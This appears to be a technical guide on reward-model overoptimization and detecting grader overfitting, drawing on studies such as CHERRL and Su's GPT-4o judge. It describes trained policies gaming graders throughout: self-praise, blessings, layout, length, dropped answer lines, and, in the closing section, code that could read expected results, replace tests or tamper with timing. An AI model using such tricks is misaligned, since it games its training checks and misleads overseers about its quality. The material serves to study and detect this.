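A different grader often lacks the same weakness. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models. At about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other, even though both models had learned from the same kind of data.

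### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they treated the scores of a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and involves no training. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

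To measure how hard they had optimized, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$KL = \text{average over answers } y \text{ from } \pi \text{ of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is zero if the policy has not changed. If every answer the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

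With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

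They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers are better throughout its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary errors of the kind in the 16-answer example can make the score rise faster than quality but can't make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so they suspected that the decline came from errors related to quality.

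Larger reward models had lower values of β, so quality held up for longer. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

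Reinforcement learning reached a similar result to best-of-n sampling, but at a much higher KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

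Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained small graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for the smallest grader, compared with 57% for M itself, although plain log M did almost as well (99.0%).

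Under this rule, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The rule also implies that a grader trained on few comparisons supports only a small change to the policy, however long the team trains. The experiments involved choosing or reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show how closely real training follows the rule.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the best possible gain in a grader's own score depends on the KL divergence in both directions between the old and new policies. The square-root rule is exact when scores follow a bell curve, but they note that real scores usually don't. In their tests, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit, while common reinforcement learning methods fell well short.

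### Errors among the best answers

A grader's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the answers that training favors. Many training runs subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{S(y)/\lambda}$$

so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of the original policy's answers makes up 63% of what the new policy writes. The lowest-scoring half makes up less than 1%. Mistakes about bad answers hardly matter, as long as the grader does not rank them near the top.

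*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how quality changes when a grader ranks some answers in reverse order. If the reversed answers are the best ones, quality looks acceptable at a low KL divergence and collapses at a higher one. If the grader ranks the best 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, quality soon approaches the ideal.

They then tried to improve rubrics for those answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, compared two strong answers that scored well on it, and added or revised criteria to tell them apart. In one medical example, the new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm a diagnosis. Repeating this with four pairs of strong answers from a range of models produced the most effective rubrics.

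| Training rubric | Health: wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Finance: wins against Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined with four strong, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

In longer runs, the policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too.

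GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the wins, so part of the improvement may be a closer match to its preferences. The experiment deliberately treated GPT-4.1 as the gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had done with their large reward model. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria were written by experts, which suggests that the improvement was not only a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences.

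Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the rubrics picked the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred. The original rubrics did so for 66.2% of pairs written by the weak base model but only 40.3% of pairs written by the stronger Qwen3-8B. The second figure is below 50% because the rubrics often couldn't separate two good answers, and ties counted as mistakes. A contract team that tests its grader on the base model's answers is measuring something like the 66% figure, but training moves the policy toward answers on which agreement is closer to 40%.

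### Planting a weakness in the grader

In most projects, nobody knows what the grader's weaknesses are or when the policy finds them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they deliberately gave the grader a known weakness. One language model scores each answer against a rubric. A second adds 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing for the reader, self-praise or a fixed layout. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

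They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four bonuses on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The table shows when the exploitation began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task.

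| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

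Without a planted bonus, the policy improved from 31.7 to 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and from 42.8 to 47.4 on the health benchmark. All six models that exploited the grader scored lower than this policy. Two of the health models still scored above their starting point, so a policy can improve at the task and exploit the grader in the same run.

On both sets of tasks, the policy learned a feature sooner if it often appeared in good answers, probably because updates that reinforce good answers also reinforce the features in them. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The pattern makes checking answers by eye less reliable, because the first tricks the policy learns will tend to look like signs of quality.

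Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread within 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because the small model could not produce it reliably. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

These results can't be used to estimate how often exploitation happens in ordinary projects. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and the researchers chose features they expected a policy to find. The rubric score that stood in for quality also came from a language model, which has its own weaknesses.

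### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A grader can score an answer wrongly because it misapplies its criteria or because the criteria omit something that matters. Suppose the rubric for a lease question requires the answer to name the clause that governs early termination. An answer that lists five clauses without saying which one governs should fail, and a grader that passes it has misapplied the criterion. Another answer names the right clause and notice period but invents a penalty that isn't in the lease. If no criterion covers invented terms, that answer deserves full marks under the rubric even though it is dangerous to a client.

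A stronger grading model can reduce the first kind of mistake but not the second. Even a lawyer would have to pass the second answer if they marked it strictly by the rubric. To catch the invented penalty, the team needs either a better rubric or a judge who is free to ignore the current one. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem even with a strong training grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model.

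The experiments with synthetic gold standards have a related limit. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between small reward models and the large one that produced their labels. They acknowledge that real projects also have a gap between the labels and what people want, which their setup could not measure. In CHERRL, the planted bonus imitates a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The refinements in *Chasing the Tail* mostly add criteria that the original rubric lacked.

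### Why early gains are often real

A policy does not necessarily exploit the grader from the first update. An untrained model often makes plain mistakes, such as missing half the question, and most graders can recognize the improvement when it stops making them. Its early answers also still resemble the ones the team used to check the grader. In the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, true quality rises fastest at the beginning. In the CHERRL runs, no exploitation appeared in the first 60 steps.

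As training removes the plain mistakes, real improvements become harder to find, and tricks that exploit the grader become a larger share of what still raises the score. The number of training steps is a poor guide to when this happens. In CHERRL, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Even an early gain may be smaller than it looks, because ordinary grading errors inflate the score from the start.

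### What a KL penalty achieves

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the grader is more reliable. Suppose 1% of the original policy's answers use a trick that adds 0.3 to the score without improving the answer. By the exponential formula above, setting λ to 0.1 multiplies the trick's odds by e³, or about 20, so it appears in 17% of answers. Halving λ to 0.05 raises the factor to e⁶, or about 400, and the trick appears in 80% of answers. This fits a result by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who show that the loss from using an imperfect grader grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

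The KL penalty restrains both real improvements and tricks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did not raise the true quality reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect was much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert views the penalty more favorably and writes that raising it reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence.

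If the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty may not stop the score from rising without a gain in quality. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and the grader scores it 1,000 units too high. Raising its probability to one in a thousand lifts the average score by about one unit but adds less than 0.01 to the KL divergence. Limiting the range of scores, as pass-or-fail grading does, prevents this.

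### Combining graders and varying the rubric

Averaging several graders reduces the errors they do not share. In the 16-answer example, four graders with unrelated errors would raise the real lead of the chosen answer from 1.25 to 1.58 units. If all four shared half of the error variance, the lead would be only 1.39, and even a thousand such graders would not raise it above 1.44.

Graders often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that using groups of reward models reduced exploitation, but several tricks still worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a group of evaluators first became more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, the group's score kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator, apparently because the policy had found answers that all the evaluators scored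 highly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead varies the criteria. At each step, it removes a random part of the rubric and scores all the answers to a question on the remaining criteria. A fixed template that satisfies certain criteria then raises the score less reliably. This method can't add criteria that were missing from the full rubric.

Teams can also retrain the grader on the policy's latest answers so that it learns to recognize new tricks. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that this slows the decline, but that each retraining helps less than the last.

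### When to stop training

Stopping training at the right time keeps most of the real gain, but the training grader's score doesn't show when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at the end of training or within 25 steps of it. In the two runs with a weak grader, quality, as rated by a panel of stronger judges, peaked much earlier.

The panel was expensive, so the researchers also developed a signal that doesn't require a judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. The researchers compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. When the gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In every run, the best point according to this signal was within 100 steps of the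 best point according to the panel. The signal can suggest which checkpoint to keep, but it doesn't measure how many of that checkpoint's passes are false credits.

The contract team would get a more direct signal of quality if a lawyer read a sample of answers every 50 steps. But if the team uses those readings to pick the checkpoint, it needs new questions for the final measurement, and preferably a different lawyer.

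## Testing whether a trained model has overfitted its grader

The contract team can look for signs of grader overfitting before it pays a lawyer to mark the whole test. It needs the saved answers from the base model and several checkpoints, because the training grader's scores can't reveal its own mistakes. It makes sense to start by reading a few dozen answers, which takes an afternoon. Having strong models regrade every checkpoint takes more time and money.

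### Reading answers and counting habits

Suppose 12 of the trained model's 42 passes are false credits. A lawyer who reads five randomly chosen passes has an 83% chance of seeing at least one false credit, and a lawyer who reads 15 has a 99.8% chance. The lawyer should also read some of the base model's passes, because every grader makes some mistakes. If 3 of the base model's 33 passes are false credits, the share has risen from 9% to 29% with training, which is the sign of overfitting.

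A learned habit can be hard to notice in a single answer. Wang and colleagues planted known weaknesses in a grader and tested whether automatic detectors could tell from the training logs when a policy began to exploit those weaknesses. Two detectors that judged each training step separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent found all six by comparing early and late answers, guessing at a habit, and then counting how often it appeared. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps.

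The contract team can do the same by hand. For ten questions, it compares the answers from the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final checkpoint side by side, and lists what has changed. A short program then measures those changes across all the saved answers, for example by counting words, headings, cited clauses and hedging phrases. In one run described in *QUBRIC* (2026), answers grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters and hedging more than doubled, while the score on validation questions declined.

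Answer length doesn't reliably show whether a model has overfitted its grader. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 4.1 times as long under a weak training grader, but also 2.8 times as long under a strong one whose credits held up much better. In the run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the validation score fell from 0.795 to 0.629 in 20 steps, even though length showed no clear trend and the answers kept their required form.

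### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four.

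Missing answer lines explain almost all of the fall. The model was supposed to finish with a line saying "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". It did so in 90.0% of its answers before training and 10.9% afterward. The answers that still had the line were right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but there were only about 35 of them, so this is weak evidence that the model kept its ability.

The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the length limit may often have cut off the final line of its answers. Every answer was cut off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. Answers averaged 136 tokens early in training and about 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart without testing the model again with a higher limit. They also trained only once, with a deliberately crude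 reward, so the size of the collapse can't be generalized to ordinary projects.

The contract team had designed a style score to warn of this kind of failure, but it failed too, because it depended almost entirely on length. The reward was pushing length up, so nearly every answer scored close to the maximum. A warning measure should therefore track something that training does not reward. For example, the team could check whether each clause quoted in an answer appears in the contract. Checking only that a reference looks plausible is not enough. On a smaller test, the trained model's answers contained 12 case names, five of them "Boxx v. Long", and all 12 passed a format check. Only a search of a case database could show which of the cases exist.

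### Comparing answers with a reference

If a question has a short known answer, a program can check whether the model's response contains it. This check exposed a false gain that Su describes in *When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026). Su was studying how to train models to decline unanswerable questions without losing other abilities. The project trained each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures, and one of the 16 runs behaved unlike the others.

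In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o passed or failed each response by comparing it with the reference answer, using long instructions from OpenAI's grader for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o also scored the model on held-out SimpleQA questions during training. The SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to roughly 95% within a few hundred more. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95%.

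Su then tested the finished model on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. It scored far below the peak on the training curve. Su does not explain the difference in the post, so the two sets of figures should be kept separate.

| Model | Judged correct by GPT-4o | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 12 of 150 (8.0%) |
| After training | 47 of 150 (31.3%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |

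GPT-4o passed 39 more responses, while the number containing the reference answer fell by two. Of the 47 responses it passed, 40 did not contain the reference answer. The same thing happened on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o passed 50.7% of the responses but only 16.0% contained the reference answer. GPT-4o gave this false credit even though its instructions included the correct answer.

The program can also make mistakes, either by missing a correct answer that is worded differently or by accepting a response that mentions the right name and then chooses another. The change from before to after training is therefore more informative than either figure alone. A sudden shift toward paraphrase is unlikely to explain dozens of passes here, because the answers are short and factual.

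Su also had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. This rules out an unlucky round of grading, but GPT-4o could still be making a mistake consistently. Similarly, if a contract team regrades its 60 answers and gets 42 again, it has learned only that its grader is stable.

Few contract questions have a one-line answer, but many call for a specific fact, such as a notice period, a liability cap or the governing law. If 25 of the 60 questions call for such a fact, the team can count how many responses state it correctly before and after training.

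### Restyling answers and grading them again

In Su's unusual run, 59% of the HotpotQA responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether this layout was causing responses to pass, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to several models' responses without changing the answers, and then graded them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the rewriter. GPT-4o was the grader in both tests.

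| Model and test | Original score | Restyled by GPT-4o | Restyled by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mixture, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mixture, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

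Restyling raised the ordinary models' scores by 7 to 17 points, so layout did affect GPT-4o's grading. Su concludes that the unusual model gained little or nothing because it already used the layout that GPT-4o scored higher. That fits three of the unusual model's four results, but on SimpleQA it gained 10 points when GPT-4o did the rewriting, almost as much as the ordinary models.

The rewriting may also have changed the content. A strong model that restyles a wrong answer may also correct it, which would help explain why most scores rose further with GPT-5. Su does not report how many restyled responses contained the reference answer, a count that would show whether this happened.

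Removing the suspicious layout is a more direct test than adding it. The contract team could have a model rewrite all 120 answers, 60 from each version, as plain paragraphs. If the base model then gets 32 passes and the trained model gets 35, the gain has shrunk from nine passes to three, and the other six probably depended on layout. A lawyer should compare a few rewritten answers with the originals to check that the rewriter did not drop a condition or an exception.

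Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that rewriting models change more than they are told to, for example by correcting typos. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, with the second rewrite reversing the first, and compare the two rewritten versions. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.50, a version with headings scores 0.62, and that version rewritten back into plain text scores 0.57. Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that headings add 0.12. But both rewrites include the same tidying, so the headings add only 0.05, the difference between the two rewrites. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of stray changes in both directions, and that those changes add to the score independently of the headings.

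A grader that passes everything would look perfectly stable in all these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines edits that should not change the grade, such as paraphrasing and changes of length, with edits that should reverse it. In the contract example, changing "30 days" to "90 days" in a correct answer should turn a pass into a fail.

Even before training begins, editing a model's answers can show what a policy is likely to exploit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Paraphrasing changed the reward by about one point. Naming a rubric item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the main advice and mentioning one more item.

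After discovering the problem, Su replaced the grader's long instructions with a few lines asking whether the response means the same as the reference answer, and removed the randomness from the grader's replies. The problem did not recur in many later runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the changes fixed it. If one run in 16 goes wrong by chance, 30 runs in a row will still be normal 14% of the time. The new grader also scores both training and evaluation, so a weakness in it might not show up in the scores.

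### Regrading every checkpoint

A second grader can show when the training grader's score stops reflecting quality. *Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much, to regrade the test answers every 20 steps. On hard medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

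If one grader's score rises during training while the other's falls, a constant difference in strictness can't explain it. At least one grader's errors must be changing as the policy changes.

A widening gap is harder to interpret if both scores are still rising. Suppose the contract team's training grader requires only the right clause, and the second grader also requires the notice period. A policy that learns to name the clause will score higher with the first grader but not with the second, even though its answers have improved. The team should read the answers that the two graders score differently before calling the gap overfitting.

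The second grader's errors can also change during training. For instance, it may mark down good answers for using headings, which would lower scores once the policy starts using them. *Rubric Dropout* therefore examined the late answers and found many repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the view that quality really had declined. In the matching science experiment, Sonnet's score fell by 22 points from its peak. All the late answers in that run reached the length limit, so missing endings may account for part of the fall.

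A general benchmark is a poor substitute for scoring the task itself with another grader. In the instruction-following runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy that learned to praise its own answers became much worse at following instructions. But its score on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark scored by a language model, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

### The share of new credit that is false

Mahmoud and colleagues regraded answers on each criterion, which shows where the false credit comes from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for both medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 test questions from its field. The training grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

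They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader passes it at one checkpoint and did not pass it at the checkpoint before. A new credit counts as false only if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{total weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{total weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the contract model earns four new credits between two checkpoints, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. The panel unanimously rejects the credit with weight 3 and one of those with weight 2. Only two of the three judges reject the other credit with weight 2, so it does not count as exploitation. The exploitation rate is (3 + 2) / 12, or 42%.

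| Training grader | Field | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points when trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, so larger models were just as prone to this failure in the one setting Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

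The exploitation rate covers only recent gains, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the final score was false. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to about 0.379, then fell to 0.360. The policy was still better than the base model by the panel's standard, although most of its latest credits were false.

The rate can also rise without the model learning a new trick. Some criteria are borderline, so their grades flip between pass and fail from one checkpoint to the next, and each return to a pass counts as a new credit. Once real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of new credits, and a lenient grader's borderline passes are often wrong. A rising rate is more convincing evidence of overfitting when the panel's score has also stopped rising, as it had in both weak-grader runs.

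The medical policies were also tested on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this drop as a quarter of the gain, but it is about a fifth according to the published scores. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and kept almost all of its gain. These results support the panel's verdicts that training had helped and that the weak-grader run went on too long.

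### What false credits look like

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the training grader had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Example from contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the notice period and the penalty, and the answer gives only the notice period |
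| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to say that one clause overrides another, and the answer only cites both |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks about termination for breach, and the answer discusses termination in general |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both and changed little during training. A team can therefore look for these mistakes in the base model's answers and expect to find the same kinds later.

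Clear instructions did not prevent these mistakes. The grading prompt required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass, yet the grader's most common mistake was accepting answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement. The contract team could split such criteria so that the notice period and the penalty are graded separately, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this remedy.

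The experiment included only one training run for each combination of grader and questions, so it could not measure variation between runs. The panel also consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the training graders. On about 3,200 verdicts per field, each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as the strong training grader did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may therefore be disagreements between equally good graders. The weak grader agreed with the experts less often, so the contrast between the weak and strong runs is more reliable than the exact rates.

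### Judging with and without the rubric

Regrading with the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. A team can check for this by having judges compare the base model's answer with the trained model's twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges should not know which model wrote which answer, and they should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favor whichever answer comes first.

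Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 500 medical questions, using the policy trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
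| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain these ratings. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. They contained more false statements, but also more statements in total. The share of statements that were false was no higher in answers that met more of the rubric.

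The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they favor the base model's shorter answers. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. The evidence that the rating fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

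*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in a different model, with three training runs. The average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that played no part in training. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone does not explain the loss.

Two judges without rubrics agreed that training had made the medical answers worse and the writing answers better. On the science answers, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons, while the other preferred the trained model in 99%. A team that had used only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion about science, whichever judge it used.

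The two studies also disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to the usual practice of adding up points, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy items. Its team kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones, and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up points therefore seems to cause about a third of the loss in that experiment, and missing criteria could cause much of the rest.

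A reversal like this gives the contract team a reason to read the answers the judges disagree about. If the answers without rubric support repeatedly include invented contract terms, the rubric needs a penalty for that. If they list the right clause among ten irrelevant ones, the team could require the correct clause before awarding any other points.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

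Mahmoud and colleagues call their judge-free stopping signal the self-internalization gap. For answers that the policy writes with the rubric in view, it equals

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right]$$

Suppose a typical word has a probability of 0.80 with the rubric in context and 0.50 without it. The gap is log 0.50 − log 0.80, or −0.47. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.65, the gap shrinks to −0.21, because the policy has learned to write more text that meets the rubric without seeing it.

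In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with a correlation of at least 0.91, so a gap that has stopped shrinking is a reason to stop training. This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good, since the gap would also shrink if they got worse. The panel checked these answers in the weak-grader runs and found that they did stay good, scoring between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout in medicine.

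The gap can't detect a bad rubric. In the strong-grader medical run, the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training. Yet judges without the rubric preferred the base model to the final policy.

### Reading the test results together

Each pattern below has at least one innocent explanation, so agreement between different tests is better evidence than a strong result on one.

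| Pattern | What it suggests | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become much longer or adopt a common layout | The policy has learned a habit that the grader rewards | The answers include useful detail that the base model left out |
| The required final answer disappears | The reward does not depend on giving an answer | A length limit cuts off the ending |
| The grader's score rises, but fewer or no more answers match the reference | The grader gives false credit | Correct answers use different words |
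| Plain restyling lowers the trained model's score much more than the base model's | Some passes depend on layout | The rewriter removes or changes content |
| The training grader's score rises while a second grader's falls | The policy has overfitted the training grader | The second grader dislikes the new style, or a length limit cuts off answers |
| The exploitation rate rises | More of the recent gain is false credit | Borderline grades flip back and forth after real gains slow |
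| Judges prefer the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it | The rubric omits something important or lets easy points offset a serious failure | The judges' instructions or tastes favor short answers |
| The self-internalization gap stops shrinking | Further training no longer helps the policy meet the rubric | The measurements vary by chance between checkpoints |

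## Graders written as code: tests, text matching and timing

A grader written as code can be overfitted. Some teams believe otherwise because headings and confident phrasing, which can raise the score a language model gives, have no effect on a program that compares two numbers or runs a set of tests. But such a program avoids errors of judgment only by checking something narrower than the goal. In the digit-replacement task, the grader that passed nearly every wrong answer was a short program.

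Graders that test or time code have a further weakness because they have to run what the policy wrote, while a text-matching grader only reads it. Unless the team prevents it, the policy's code may be able to read the expected results, replace the tests or tamper with the clock.

### Text matching

A program has to find the answer in a response before it can compare that answer with the reference. Suppose the contract team grades questions about notice periods with a program that passes any response containing "30 days". A response that lists every period in the lease (10, 30 and 90 days) passes, while one that correctly says "thirty days" fails. Training makes the first kind of response more common and the second kind rarer. Both changes raise the score, even if the model reads the lease no better than before.

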